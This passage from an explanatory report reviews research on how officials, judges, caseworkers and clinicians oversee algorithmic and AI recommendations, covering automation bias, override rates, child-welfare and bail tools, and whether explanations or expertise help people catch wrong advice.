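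The results are good evidence that the word "algorithm" does not by itself make people obedient, but weaker evidence about how well people catch errors. The task had no right answer, so the experiments could not measure how often participants caught errors or raised false alarms. A participant who believed the claim of 95 percent accuracy also had a decent reason to follow the score. The contradicting evidence appeared in the same table as the score, so the experiments did not test whether people would look for it.

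The second and third experiments also tested selective adherence, people's tendency to follow advice more readily when it fits their beliefs or stereotypes. For some participants, the teacher with the lowest score had the surname El Amrani, common among Dutch people of Moroccan descent, instead of a typical Dutch name. Among the 792 citizens of Dutch descent in the second experiment, 12.3 percent dismissed this teacher when she had the Moroccan name and 8.6 percent when she had a Dutch one.

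This finding is statistically significant only in a one-sided test, which counts only differences in the predicted direction (p = 0.042, against 0.083 in a two-sided test). The researchers had registered the prediction in advance, which justifies the choice, but the effect was no longer significant when they left out people who had not read the task properly. Most of the difference came from participants who thought consultants had produced the score. Among them, 12.9 percent dismissed the teacher with the Moroccan name and 6.2 percent the one with the Dutch name. Among those who thought an algorithm had produced it, the figures were 11.6 and 10.6 percent. The sample was too small to establish that the effect differed between consultants and algorithms, but the experiment offers little direct evidence of selective adherence to algorithms.

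Among civil servants the pattern was reversed, with 5.0 percent dismissing the low-scoring teacher with the Moroccan name and 8.3 percent the one with the Dutch name. The Dutch government had resigned over the childcare benefits scandal only weeks before, and a third of the participants named that scandal when asked for an example of a public body using algorithms. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc think the scandal had made them alert to discrimination. This is plausible, since participants who had not known that public bodies use algorithms followed the algorithm about as often as the consultants. However, the timing and the type of participant had both changed since the second experiment, so the scandal may not be the only reason. Civil servants may also have been more careful about how their answers would look.

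In signal detection terms, selective adherence means using different thresholds for different groups. If an algorithm wrongly flags 100 people in each of two groups, and the overseer clears 60 in one and 40 in the other, the final decisions treat the groups unequally even though the algorithm did not. Experiments by Green and Chen in 2019, which Alon-Barkat and Busuioc review, found a similar pattern among American lay people who predicted reoffending. The participants followed the algorithm more closely when it rated a Black defendant as high risk or a white defendant as low risk.

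### Wrong answers from a chatbot

A more recent experiment, *LLMs in social services* (Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues, 2026), gave caseworkers wrong answers from a language model. It recruited 125 caseworkers from nonprofit organisations in Los Angeles between May and July 2025. They help people apply for benefits but do not decide on the applications. Each answered 45 multiple-choice questions about the rules for food assistance, such as whether a client may deduct the cost of travelling to a doctor. Thirty-one had no help, and the other 94 saw a chatbot's suggestion with every question.

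The suggestions appeared to be live, but the researchers had chosen them beforehand, and former or current auditors of the programme had checked which were right. This let the researchers create chatbots with ten levels of accuracy, from 53 to 100 percent. For 35 of the questions, some participants saw a wrong suggestion, which allows a direct comparison. The first three columns of figures show how often caseworkers answered correctly. The last column, calculated from these, gives the share of suggestions that must be right before caseworkers do better with the chatbot than without it.

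| Questions | No suggestion | Right suggestion | Wrong suggestion | Chatbot accuracy needed to help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy (4) | 75.0% | 85.4% | 29.7% | 81% |
| Medium (11) | 53.9% | 79.1% | 22.2% | 56% |
| Hard (20) | 22.4% | 67.7% | 13.2% | 17% |
| All 35 | 38.0% | 72.9% | 18.5% | 36% |

On easy questions, three out of four caseworkers answered correctly on their own, but fewer than one in three did so after a wrong suggestion. Many therefore got a question wrong that they would have got right alone, so subject knowledge did not reliably protect them. On hard questions, caseworkers scored so low on their own that even a poor chatbot would have raised their score.

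The contrast is probably somewhat exaggerated. The researchers sorted the questions by how well the group without suggestions had answered them, so a question that group answered well by chance was more likely to count as easy. The comparison also included only four easy questions.

When the suggestion was right, caseworkers still answered wrongly 27 percent of the time. They must have rejected the suggestion to do so, which makes 27 percent the false alarm rate. When the suggestion was wrong, 18.5 percent reached the right answer, so the catch rate was at least that high. It was probably higher, since some people will have rejected the wrong suggestion and then chosen another wrong answer. With four or five options, an overseer can spot an error and still not know what to do instead, unlike in a yes-or-no decision.

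Other results suggest that the caseworkers could barely tell right suggestions from wrong ones. They reported following about 70 percent of suggestions, and they did not agree significantly more often with good chatbots than with bad ones. People who can recognise wrong answers should agree less often with a chatbot that gives more of them. The caseworkers' estimates of the chatbot's accuracy were also almost unrelated to its real accuracy, with a correlation of 0.04.

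The same failure to tell good advice from bad lowered their scores when the chatbot was accurate. With chatbots that were right at least 96 percent of the time, caseworkers scored 76 percent on average, well above the 49 percent of the group without help but at least 20 points below what they would have scored by copying the chatbot's answers. Gosciak and colleagues call this an "AI underreliance plateau" and attribute it to a lack of trust. But caseworkers who cannot judge a chatbot's quality cannot know that they should copy it. In this test, following the chatbot more often tended to raise scores whatever its quality, because even the worst one was right about as often as caseworkers without help.

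The test was harder than ordinary work in two ways. The researchers asked participants not to look anything up, whereas caseworkers can consult the policy manual on the job. They also based the questions on errors that government auditors find in real cases, and participants said that only about half the questions resembled their daily work. The test was easier in another way, because multiple-choice answers are short and clearly right or wrong. The actual chatbot that inspired the study answered 85 percent of a sample of 89 questions correctly in multiple-choice form, but only 76 percent when it had to write out its answers.

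Much of what language models write for officials has no single right answer. Magesh, Martin and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration*, tested a model that drafts follow-up questions for people who claim unemployment benefits in Colorado and for their former employers. Eight adjudicators worked on old claims, using the model in alternate weeks. All eight called the tool useful and said they needed to edit its drafts. Reviewers who did not know which questionnaires had involved the model saw no reliable difference in quality, and the model saved an average of four seconds.

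The Colorado trial contained no planted errors, so it cannot show how many errors the adjudicators would have caught. It does show that checking takes time. On complex claims, the time they spent editing cancelled out the time the model had saved them. An agency that relies on saving that time may in effect be relying on its staff to check less.

### Checking the work of an agent

Unlike a chatbot, an AI agent carries out a task in several steps and hands over the finished work. Dissanayake and colleagues studied programming rather than public services, but their experiment let them follow step by step how people checked an agent's work. The 36 participants, aged 19 to 35 and mostly intermediate programmers, each used an agent for six short tasks. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, and in two others it contained an error that made an automatic test fail, with a comment that pointed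 out the problem. In the remaining two, it contained a silent defect, an error that the test did not detect. The researchers warned participants that passing the test did not prove that the code met every requirement.

Participants repaired 28 of the 71 silent defects with usable results, or 39 percent. In 65 of the 71 tasks, they did some checking beyond the compulsory test. In 23 of these, they made only general checks, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its own work. In 40, they examined a risk connected with the actual requirements, which produced evidence of the defect in 35 tasks. Participants understood the evidence in 30 of those and repaired the code in 26. They repaired the other two of the 28 defects in other ways.

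One task was to calculate a member's balance from charges, refunds and cancellations. The agent's code ignored refunds. Rerunning the example or testing a cancelled charge would not necessarily reveal this, but a participant who entered a charge and an equal refund would see that the balance was not zero. Similarly, rereading a summary of an asylum interview does not reveal what the summary omits.

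Participants' confidence did not reliably indicate success. Those who had missed a defect rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 34 of 43 cases. Time was a better indicator. Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they dealt with the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they did not. This does not prove that more time would have helped the others, since repairing a defect also takes time. Advanced programmers repaired 57 percent of silent defects and beginners 17 percent, but these groups had only seven and six members. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference.

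A visible failure may have briefly made people more careful. Participants repaired 12 of 24 silent defects that came directly after a task with a failed test, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. If this difference holds up, a single success is enough to make people relax again, but the second figure comes from only six participants. Over the whole experiment, people did no better on silent defects after a visible failure than before one.

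Participants improved after the first three tasks, once the researchers had shown them which of their solutions were wrong. They repaired 28 percent of silent defects before this feedback and 51 percent after it. They did not check more often, but their checks were better targeted and they more often understood what they found. Practice may explain part of the improvement. The agent's work was also faulty in two thirds of the tasks, so most participants had recent mistakes to learn from. An official whose tool is right 95 percent of the time would rarely have that opportunity.

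## What officials do with wrong scores in real services

Participants in an experiment know that their answers will not harm any child. Officials in real services have more at stake and usually know more about each case, but researchers cannot deliberately show them wrong scores without putting people at risk. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, a software fault produced wrong scores, and the county let researchers study how its staff responded.

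### The Allegheny hotline

When people call Allegheny County's child welfare hotline to report suspected abuse or neglect, a call screener decides whether to send an investigator to the family. In August 2016 the county gave its screeners the Allegheny Family Screening Tool. The tool uses county records on everyone involved, including earlier welfare cases, criminal justice and behavioural health, to estimate the chance that the authorities will remove each child from home and the chance that someone will report the child again. It converts each estimate into a score from 1 to 20 and shows only the highest score in the family. If any child has a removal score of 18 or more, it also shows a "mandatory screen-in" flag, and the screener needs a supervisor's approval to decide against an investigation.

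The tool's live database queries wrongly returned zeros for some records, so a family with a long history could look as if it had none. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) recalculated the scores for calls up to December 2017 and compared them with the scores screeners had seen. Most of the displayed scores were equal or close to the recalculated ones. A recalculated score is "correct" only in the sense that the model would have produced it from the right data.

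Screeners relied on more than the displayed score. Among families with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they sent an investigator to almost 60 percent of those whose correct score was higher, but to only about 30 percent of the rest. Investigators opened a case for more than half of the families they visited in the first group, compared with 15 percent in the second. The extra visits therefore seem to have been justified.

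The evidence on scores that were too high is weaker. Screeners ordered an investigation for 57 percent of families whose displayed flag was a mistake, compared with 66 percent of all families with a displayed flag. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova, 2022), the follow-up study, reports only 41 mistaken flags, so few that chance alone could produce a gap of this size.

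The follow-up also found weak evidence of automation bias. Wrongly flagged families were more likely to be investigated than similar families without a flag, and less likely to need services once an investigator had visited. Neither result was statistically significant by the study's standard. But disagreeing with a flag took more work than agreeing with it, so some screeners may well have let doubtful flags stand.

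### What the screeners could see

The fault did not affect what callers told screeners or the family histories that screeners could look up in the county's records system. Many screeners had also learned the job before the tool existed, so they were used to reading the records themselves.

This makes it hard to tell whether screeners recognised wrong scores. A screener who read the records and ignored the displayed score would produce the same pattern, because the correct score comes from those records. Screeners did pay some attention to the tool. After its launch, they investigated 71 percent of families whose correct score called for a flag, up from 58 percent, while the overall investigation rate stayed at around 45 percent. Yet among these families the rate hardly depended on the displayed score, even when the displayed removal score was more than 12 points too low. Fogliato and colleagues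 point out that most of these families still had fairly high displayed scores. They also suggest that the tool may have led screeners to pay more attention to family history in general.

The fault also did not affect scores at random, since Fogliato and colleagues could partly predict from a family's characteristics how far its score would be off. Families whose scores were too low may therefore have been in more danger than other families with the same correct score, and their callers may have described something more alarming. Screeners would then have had a reason to investigate that was unrelated to the wrong score. The study also cannot show how many children in danger the screeners missed, because investigators learned nothing about the families they never visited (the problem of selective labels).

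The screeners resisted wrong scores but did not find the fault behind them. The tool displayed a score without the inputs used to calculate it. De-Arteaga and colleagues think screeners might have discovered the problem if the tool had shown the inputs, because a zero would have contradicted a thick file. But the screeners might also have trusted the displayed inputs and stopped opening the file.

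### A randomised trial in Colorado

*Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) describes a randomised trial of a similar tool in a large Colorado county between November 2020 and March 2022. There, teams of about five social workers meet every weekday morning to decide which reported families to investigate. The tool estimates the chance that the authorities will remove a child from home within two years and shows it as a score from 1 to 20. It draws mostly on the family's past contact with child protection and does not use any information about the new allegation.

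The trial covered 4,681 children. Teams could look up the score during their discussions for a random half of the families, while the screen showed no score for the other half. Families that were reported again stayed in the same group. Teams wrote down the score in at least 73 percent of the cases where they could see it. The researchers measured harm by counting six kinds of visit in statewide hospital records that are associated with abuse or neglect, such as visits for injuries and exposure to drugs.

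| Outcome | Without the score | Change with the score | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Index of all six kinds of visit | 0 (by definition) | −0.05 standard deviations | 0.046 |
| Injury admissions per child | 0.166 | −0.034 (−21%) | 0.068 |
| Visits related to drugs or alcohol, per child | 0.079 | −0.034 (−44%) | 0.063 |
| Children in the worst 1% of the index | 1.5% | −0.9 points (−60%) | 0.004 |

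These results are encouraging but less certain than the percentages make them look. The researchers had registered the six kinds of visit in advance, but not the method of combining them or the analysis of the worst 1 percent. All six moved in the right direction, but none was statistically significant on its own at the usual 5 percent level. For injuries, the data fit anything from a fall of about 43 percent to a rise of 2 percent. The trial also found no detectable change in the number of repeat reports or removals, although it was too small to find even a large effect on removals.

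One check suggests that the score itself made a difference. The tool was temporarily unavailable for 11 percent of the children whose teams should have seen a score, and these children did about as well as those in the control group.

With the tool, teams chose different children to investigate among those with the same score. They still investigated about 30 percent of children, and high scorers no more often than before, so extra investigations of high scorers do not explain the improvement. The children they decided not to investigate went on to suffer less harm than before, and investigators found injuries on about 11 percent of the children they visited, up from 6 percent.

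With the score available, teams wrote about siblings and custody somewhat more often in their notes, and used more words that separate past from present, such as "prior" and "new". Grimon and Mills think that the score saved teams from adding up a long history, so they could concentrate on what the new report meant given that history. A child with many earlier reports gets a high score, but the family should not get a visit if the latest caller describes nothing that counts as abuse or neglect under state law. A clear allegation of sexual abuse must lead to a visit even if the child has no history. The trial cannot rule out that any number on the screen would have worked, simply by reminding people to consider the family's past.

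State law did not allow a test of the algorithm on its own, so Grimon and Mills simulated a rule that investigates the 30 percent of children with the highest scores. They favoured the rule by assuming that children whom the teams had investigated, but the rule would have skipped, would have been just as well off without a visit. Under realistic assumptions about the benefits of an investigation, the teams with the score still did slightly better than the rule, but the difference was not statistically significant. The paper's abstract claims that people and algorithm together "would outperform" automation, which is stronger than the estimate for children's health allows. Still, it counts in the teams' favour that the rule did not beat them even with such a generous assumption.

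Nobody planted errors in this trial, so it can't show how often people caught them. The tool gave a score but no recommendation, so there were no overrides to count either.

### Judges who would do better with a coin

The results are much worse for bail judges, who decide which defendants stay in jail while awaiting trial. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied 37,855 cases before 62 judges in a large city in the eastern United States between 2016 and 2020. An algorithm scores each defendant's risk of what the researchers call misconduct (missing court or being arrested again) and recommends release or detention. The judges overrode its recommendation in 18 percent of cases.

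An evaluation of these overrides has to separate skill from leniency. A judge who releases more people than the algorithm recommends will usually see more misconduct, even if she is excellent at identifying dangerous defendants. The researchers therefore compare each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. If she releases 80 percent of her defendants, they compare her results with what would have happened if the algorithm had released the 80 percent with the lowest scores.

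The difficulty is that some of those people were in jail, so nobody knows how they would have behaved. The researchers get around this by using the fact that cases within a shift reach judges more or less at random, so all judges face a similar mix of defendants. An example with invented numbers shows how it works:

1. Among defendants below the algorithm's cutoff, some judges release 80 percent and see misconduct in 13 percent of those they release. Others release 90 percent and see 14 percent.
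2. Since the defendants are alike on average, the extra misconduct comes from releasing more of them. Extending the line to a release rate of 100 percent gives 15 percent, which estimates the misconduct rate if everyone below the cutoff went free.
3. The judge in question also releases 80 percent of all her defendants, but 17 percent of them miss court or end up under arrest again. Her choices therefore led to 2 points more misconduct than the algorithm's would have.

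In the real data, the misconduct rate was on average 2.4 percentage points, or about 15 percent, higher under the judges' decisions than it would have been under the algorithm's. Angelova and colleagues estimate that 90 percent of judges did worse than the algorithm and 10 percent did better. Nearly 70 percent would have had less misconduct if they had chosen their overrides at random.

The method depends on extending the line correctly, though the researchers got similar results when they drew it in several ways. Without the random assignment of cases, the data would have been almost useless for this purpose. The share of judges who do worse than the algorithm could then be anywhere from 0 to 98 percent, depending on whether one assumes that all the detained defendants would have behaved well or that all would have misbehaved.

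The comparison also assumes that judges are trying only to prevent misconduct. A judge who releases a riskier defendant because he has small children at home looks unskilled by this measure. In this city the law forbids judges from considering such things, and the results were similar for different groups of defendants and types of misconduct. Both facts make it unlikely that most judges were pursuing another goal.

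### How to read an override rate

Agencies often count overrides because they are easy to count, but the rates from different services are hard to compare, partly because they measure different things. The bail judges overrode 18 percent of all recommendations, including 12 percent of those to release and 54 percent of those to detain. The Allegheny screeners rejected about a third of flags, but that rate covers only the families with the highest risk. The Dutch probation officers agreed with OxRec 78 percent of the time across all risk categories.

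Two identical override rates can mean opposite things. Each invented agency in this table makes 1,000 yes-or-no decisions, and its officials override 40 recommendations.

| Agency | Wrong recommendations | Overrides of wrong ones | Overrides of right ones | Wrong decisions in the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good algorithm, alert officials | 50 | 35 | 5 | 20 |
| Good algorithm, officials who override at random | 50 | 2 | 38 | 86 |
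| Poor algorithm, officials who rarely object | 200 | 36 | 4 | 168 |

All three agencies have an override rate of 4 percent. A manager in the third would be wrong to cite that rate as proof that staff are satisfied with the tool, as would a critic of the first who called it proof of blind trust.

In the bail data, judges who did better than the algorithm overrode it about as often as judges who did worse, so the override rate did not show whose decisions were better. A change in the rate can be just as uninformative. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that judges facing re-election followed recommendations to detain much more often just before the vote. Misconduct hardly changed, so following the algorithm more often had not made their decisions more accurate.

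Officials can also use their discretion before the algorithm produces a result, and override rates don't measure this. Polish job centres used an algorithm from 2014 to 2019 to sort unemployed people into profiles that determined what help they could get, according to GISWatch, a publication on technology and rights. A counsellor interviewed each person and chose a predefined answer to each question. The question about the main obstacle to finding work, for example, had 22 possible answers, according to HIIG, a German institute for internet research. A counsellor who expected the algorithm to assign the wrong profile could have picked a different answer, and the records would have shown no disagreement between the two.

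The unemployed could do little to correct the result themselves. *Changing social citizenship through information technology* reports that the ministry advised counsellors to hide the questionnaire and its standard answers from them to prevent cheating. According to AlgorithmWatch's *Poland*, the unemployed also could not challenge the computer's decision.

The Polish algorithm also shows why officials' agreement with an algorithm is poor evidence of its quality. Sztandar-Sztanderska, Kotnarowski and Zieleńska (2021), in *Are the algorithms misleading?*, found that it used unreliable data and misapplied a psychometric model, and that its designers fitted the formula to their prior assumptions instead of to the results of their analyses. The profiles would have had the same flaws even if counsellors had accepted every one. Likewise, a low override rate would be compatible with any row of the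 table for both VioGén, which Spanish police use to assess the danger to women who report a violent partner, and RisCanvi, which Catalan prisons use to assess prisoners' risk of reoffending.

In June 2017, a risk tool for immigration detention in the United States stopped recommending release. *Risk Assessment as Policy* found that officers became only slightly more likely to override a recommendation to detain, although the tool now made it far more often. Supervisors also became more likely to overrule officers who wanted to release someone. This is much better evidence of deference than an override rate, because the recommendations changed while the cases did not. But officers may have been deferring to their agency rather than to the tool, since they could easily have understood the change as a new policy.

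In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright used a similar comparison to separate the effect of the recommendation from that of the prediction. Bail judges received an explicit recommendation in some cases and not in others. In borderline cases, a recommendation to be lenient increased lenient decisions by 30 to 40 percent. In *Who decides?*, an account of the research, McKay (2025) notes that decisions changed even where the predicted risk had not. Albright's explanation is that a recommendation changes the consequences of a decision for the judge. For example, a judge who releases someone against advice may expect more blame if it goes badly.

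Deference does no harm when the recommendation is right, so these comparisons only partly answer the question. Officials may rarely override an algorithm because they trust it blindly or because it is good. To find out which, an agency would have to compare their decisions on similar cases when they receive a right recommendation, a wrong one or none. If officials accept wrong recommendations as readily as right ones, and more often than they would reach the same answers unaided, they are trusting the algorithm blindly. If they reject most of the wrong ones and the override rate is still low, the algorithm is probably good.

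### When expert judgement helped and when it hurt

The child protection workers heard the caller's account of what was happening at the time, which was useful information that the algorithm lacked. The bail judges had less to add, because they usually decided from a written report before the hearing. The hearing lasted less than five minutes, and the judges typically asked the defendant nothing.

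But the report also contained facts that the algorithm did not use, such as signs of mental illness, and some judges used these facts better than others. To test this, Angelova and colleagues built a model of each judge that predicted the judge's decisions from the algorithm's inputs alone. The better judges outperformed their models, which suggests that the additional facts helped them. The other judges did worse than their models, so the additional facts mostly distracted them.

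The weaker judges gave too much weight to an address outside the state, which is a weak sign of risk. After hearing a case in which a released defendant had been arrested for serious violence, they detained more low-risk people, with no detectable effect on misconduct. In a survey, they attached more importance to demographic factors such as race, while the better judges named mental health, drug problems and money. The weaker judges were also more likely to have worked in law enforcement. These contrasts are tentative, because 10 percent of 62 judges is only about six people, and the estimates are too imprecise to identify those six with confidence.

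In Colorado, nearly all the benefit came from complicated cases, such as those where the team's notes recorded uncertainty or the discussion took at least 15 minutes. The teams may also have benefited from having to agree on a decision, since one member can notice what another has missed. However, every team in the trial had to agree, so there were no other teams to compare them with, and larger teams did not reduce harm detectably more than smaller ones.

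Experience without the algorithm may also matter. Allegheny's screeners could rely on skills they had learned before the algorithm was introduced in 2016. De-Arteaga and colleagues leave open whether people who start the job with a score on the screen would learn to read the records equally well.

Part of the contrast between social workers and judges comes from how the researchers measured success. The bail study measured judges' performance by the outcome the algorithm was built to predict. The Colorado algorithm predicted removal from home, but the researchers assessed the teams by injuries and other harm to children, which child protection more directly aims to prevent. An official has more room to improve on an algorithm when its prediction covers only part of what the agency is trying to achieve.

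## Whether explanations, experience and training help

The child protection teams in Colorado had information about each family that the algorithm lacked. Agencies hope to give other officials a similar advantage by having the software explain its recommendations, choosing experienced staff and training them. Each of these could help officials tell right recommendations from wrong ones, or could only change how willing they are to accept any recommendation.

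### What an explanation can reveal

In *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, Haag (2026) sorts explanations by the question a user might ask, such as why the model gave this result or what would change it. The table applies the common types of explanation, along with rules and confidence figures, to Anna's claim for an advance.

| The official sees | In Anna's case | Error this could expose | Error it leaves hidden |
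|---|---|---|---|
| The rule | "Three claims from one address in a year: high risk" | A rule that misstates the law or does not fit the facts | A relevant fact that nobody entered |
| Factor weights | The address raised the score most | A factor that should not count for this person | A wrong weight, unless she knows the right one |
| Highlighted evidence | The address line on the form | Reliance on an irrelevant part of the file | A misreading of the relevant part |
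| A change that would reverse the result | "With one earlier claim, low risk" | A trivial detail that tips the decision | A threshold in the wrong place |
| Similar past cases | Five refused claims from shared houses | A comparison that does not fit | Past refusals that were themselves wrong |
| A confidence figure | 83 percent | A borderline result | An error about which the model is confident |

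In a complex model, factors have no fixed weights, so software has to estimate how much each one contributed to a particular score. A common method, SHAP, does this by adding factors in different orders. Suppose an average claimant scores 0.30. Anna's address alone would raise this to 0.60, her new bank account alone would raise it to 0.40, and both together would raise it to 0.83. The address adds 0.30 if it comes first and 0.43 if it comes second, and SHAP reports the average, 0.365. The same calculation gives 0.165 for the bank account, and the two contributions add up to the full difference of 0.53.

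An official who sees these figures knows to ask about the address. But the figures describe the model and contain no new information about Anna. A model that gave addresses far too much weight would produce an equally tidy explanation.

### Clinicians and a biased model

The US Food and Drug Administration has asked developers of medical AI to make its logic transparent so that clinicians can review it. In a 2023 study in the medical journal JAMA, Sarah Jabbour and colleagues tested whether this protects patients. Hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants, 457 in all from 13 US states, assessed descriptions, including chest X-rays, of real patients with acute respiratory failure. For each patient, they judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was a cause.

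The clinicians assessed two patients without help and six with an AI model's estimates. Three of the six estimates came from a reasonably accurate model and three from a deliberately biased one. One biased model, for example, gave a high chance of pneumonia to patients aged 80 or older. For 226 of the clinicians, the software also laid a heatmap over the X-ray that marked the areas with the most influence on the estimate. Without AI, clinicians were right 73 percent of the time, and their accuracy changed as follows:

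| Model | Without explanation | With heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Reasonably accurate | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

With the biased model, clinicians who saw heatmaps did about 2.3 points better than those who did not, but the 95 percent confidence interval runs from 2.7 points worse to 7.2 points better. The heatmaps therefore did not undo all the damage, though they may have undone some of it. MDedge's *Systemic Bias in AI Models May Undermine Diagnostic Accuracy* reports that the biased model mainly lowered specificity, meaning clinicians more often diagnosed a disease the patient did not have.

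The researchers had meant the bias to be obvious. On the X-rays of older patients, the heatmap marked features outside the lungs, such as low bone density, which is a sign of age. In University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, Jabbour points out that a clinician has to understand both the explanation and what it communicates. The clinician has to know that a bright patch marks what influenced the model, notice that it lies outside the lungs, work out that the model is responding to age, and then disregard an estimate that may look plausible. The heatmap helps only with noticing where the patch is. Radiologists might have managed the other steps more often, and clinicians have less reason to try in an online survey than with a real patient.

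### Better judgement or more acceptance

Later research has not found explanations to be much more effective. Haag's meta-analysis combines results from 27 articles. In its comparisons of AI advice with and without explanations, which cover 7,706 participants, explanations added little to performance. The type of explanation made no significant difference, and studies with a higher risk of bias tended to report larger gains.

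In *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (2021), Alufaisan, Marusich and colleagues tested 300 lay participants on predicting reoffending and income. Some saw an AI prediction, and others saw a prediction with a rule that explained it. In a typical result, participants could to some extent tell right predictions from wrong ones, but the rules did not make them detectably better at it.

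Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) report a more favourable result in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*. They asked 101 American radiologists to diagnose 20 published cases. One group worked alone, and the others saw diagnoses from GPT-4, an older language model, in one of three formats. The last two columns give ranges because the researchers separated correct explanations from incorrect ones.

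| Format | GPT-4 was right | Radiologists' accuracy compared with no help | Followed right diagnoses | Followed wrong diagnoses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis with little or no explanation | 75% | +5.0 points | 81–90% | 25–31% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | +12.2 points | 91–94% | 30% |
| Ranked list of five diagnoses | 65% (first on the list) | +2.5 points | 75–88% | 63–80% |

Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the reasoning helped radiologists to identify and correct errors. It helped much more than the list, which may have seemed to contain every possibility. But radiologists caught about 70 percent of the wrong diagnoses whether they saw the reasoning or only a diagnosis. Those who saw the reasoning accepted more of the right diagnoses, and GPT-4 was right slightly more often in that format. In the cases where GPT-4 was equally right or wrong in every format, the advantage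 of the reasoning was no longer significant. The catch rate with reasoning is also based on only four cases.

Greater acceptance helped here because GPT-4 alone was more accurate than any group of radiologists. If an explanation raises people's acceptance of both right and wrong recommendations by ten percentage points, their accuracy in yes-or-no decisions rises by six points when the AI is right 80 percent of the time, stays the same when it is right half the time, and falls by four points when it is right 30 percent of the time. The same effect on people can therefore appear helpful in one study and harmful in another. The earlier experiments reviewed in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) are consistent with this, since explanations made people follow advice more without making them better at telling right advice from wrong.

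*Unveiling the hidden layer* (Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues, 2026) tested AI advice that was right only half the time. In March 2025, 200 people recruited online judged whether each of twelve cars was worth more than $15,000, and could change their answer after seeing the AI's. About half of them also saw an explanation in the form of SHAP figures for the car's features. On average, participants switched from right to wrong 1.0 times and from wrong to right 0.6 times, so the advice made them slightly less accurate. The published correlations imply that people who saw explanations switched from right to wrong about 0.3 times more than those who didn't, but this difference could be due to chance.

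The paper's stronger claims come from a questionnaire. Participants who felt they understood the AI also tended to see it as more competent and more responsible for the outcome, and both attitudes were associated with more harmful switches. Among people with similar levels of trust and similar views on responsibility, those who felt they understood the AI made fewer such switches. An explanation could therefore help people judge the advice while also persuading them to judge it less carefully. But the researchers assigned only the explanations at random, so people who readily defer to machines may have just rated the AI highly on everything.

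Two studies of doctors diagnosing melanoma, a skin cancer, show how small the effect of explanations can be. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (2024), AI advice raised accuracy from 66.2 to 72.3 percent among 116 participants, and adding explanations produced no significant further gain. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (2025), adding explanations raised accuracy from 79.9 percent with AI advice alone to 82.7 percent among 76 dermatologists, although 20 of them did worse with explanations. The second group was more accurate even without explanations, so the doctors or the images probably differed between the studies. A true gain of two or three points is also small enough that one study could easily detect it and another miss it.

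Explanations also take time to read. GPT-4's step-by-step reasoning averaged 189 words, compared with 63 for the diagnosis alone. At 200 words a minute, that adds nearly 40 seconds of reading per case, not counting the time needed to check the reasoning.

### When a confidence figure is useful

If an AI's confidence figures are well calibrated, about three in ten recommendations made with 70 percent confidence should be wrong, but an official cannot tell from the figure which ones. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy*, summarise a meta-analysis of 74 studies in which people with AI advice did worse on average than the better of the person or the AI working alone. Displaying the AI's confidence did not change this.

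Confidence may be more useful for deciding who should handle a case. *Collaborative strategies for deploying artificial intelligence to complement physician diagnoses* (2023) compared doctors with an AI model that looked for acute respiratory distress syndrome, a form of lung failure, on chest X-rays. The doctors were more accurate where the model was less confident, and the model was often more accurate where the doctors were unsure. Results were best when the model read every X-ray first and doctors read the ones it was uncertain about. If an agency copied this arrangement, nobody would check the cases where the model was confident but wrong, so the agency would first need to know how common and how harmful those errors are.

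### Knowing the field and knowing the tool

Subject knowledge offers some protection. *AI Knows Best?* (2025), a study of how people judge tutoring, cites research in which non-experts were more likely to rely too much on AI because they were less able to tell whether it was right. But expertise did not fully protect the clinicians in Jabbour's experiment, or the Los Angeles caseworkers who got easy questions wrong after a chatbot misled them. The benefit of expertise depends on whether it gives people evidence that the algorithm has not already used.

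Of 100 claimants with Anna's score, 17 are honest. Suppose that 80 percent of honest claimants can produce a convincing tenancy agreement, but only 10 percent of dishonest ones can. Then about 14 honest and 8 dishonest people will produce one. Because the model's score did not take the agreement into account, producing one raises the chance that a claimant is honest from 17 to 62 percent.

If an official has learned from experience that shared houses attract fraud, he may count Anna's address against her when the model has already done so. That would make him more certain without telling him anything new about her. His agreement with the model may not be an independent opinion, because the model was trained partly on refusals by officials like him. Users' sense that a tool helps them is equally weak evidence that it does. In *Evaluation of a Deep Learning and XAI based Facial Phenotyping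 Tool* (2025), clinicians diagnosing genetic conditions from photographs found AI support useful, especially when it matched their own reasoning, but it had little effect on their overall performance.

Knowing where a particular tool tends to fail is a separate kind of expertise. A probation officer may know a great deal about psychosis without knowing that the Dutch version of OxRec does not take it into account. Knowing a tool's weak spots helps an overseer decide when to act on her doubts. The overseer in the earlier example, who catches 60 percent of wrong recommendations and rejects 10 percent of right ones, turned 50 errors in 1,000 cases into 115. If 34 of the 50 errors fall among 200 claims from shared houses and she overrides only in that group, she corrects about 20 errors and creates about 17, leaving 46 or 47. The total falls because she no longer rejects correct recommendations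 among the other 800 claims, where the algorithm is nearly always right, even though she judges individual files no better than before.

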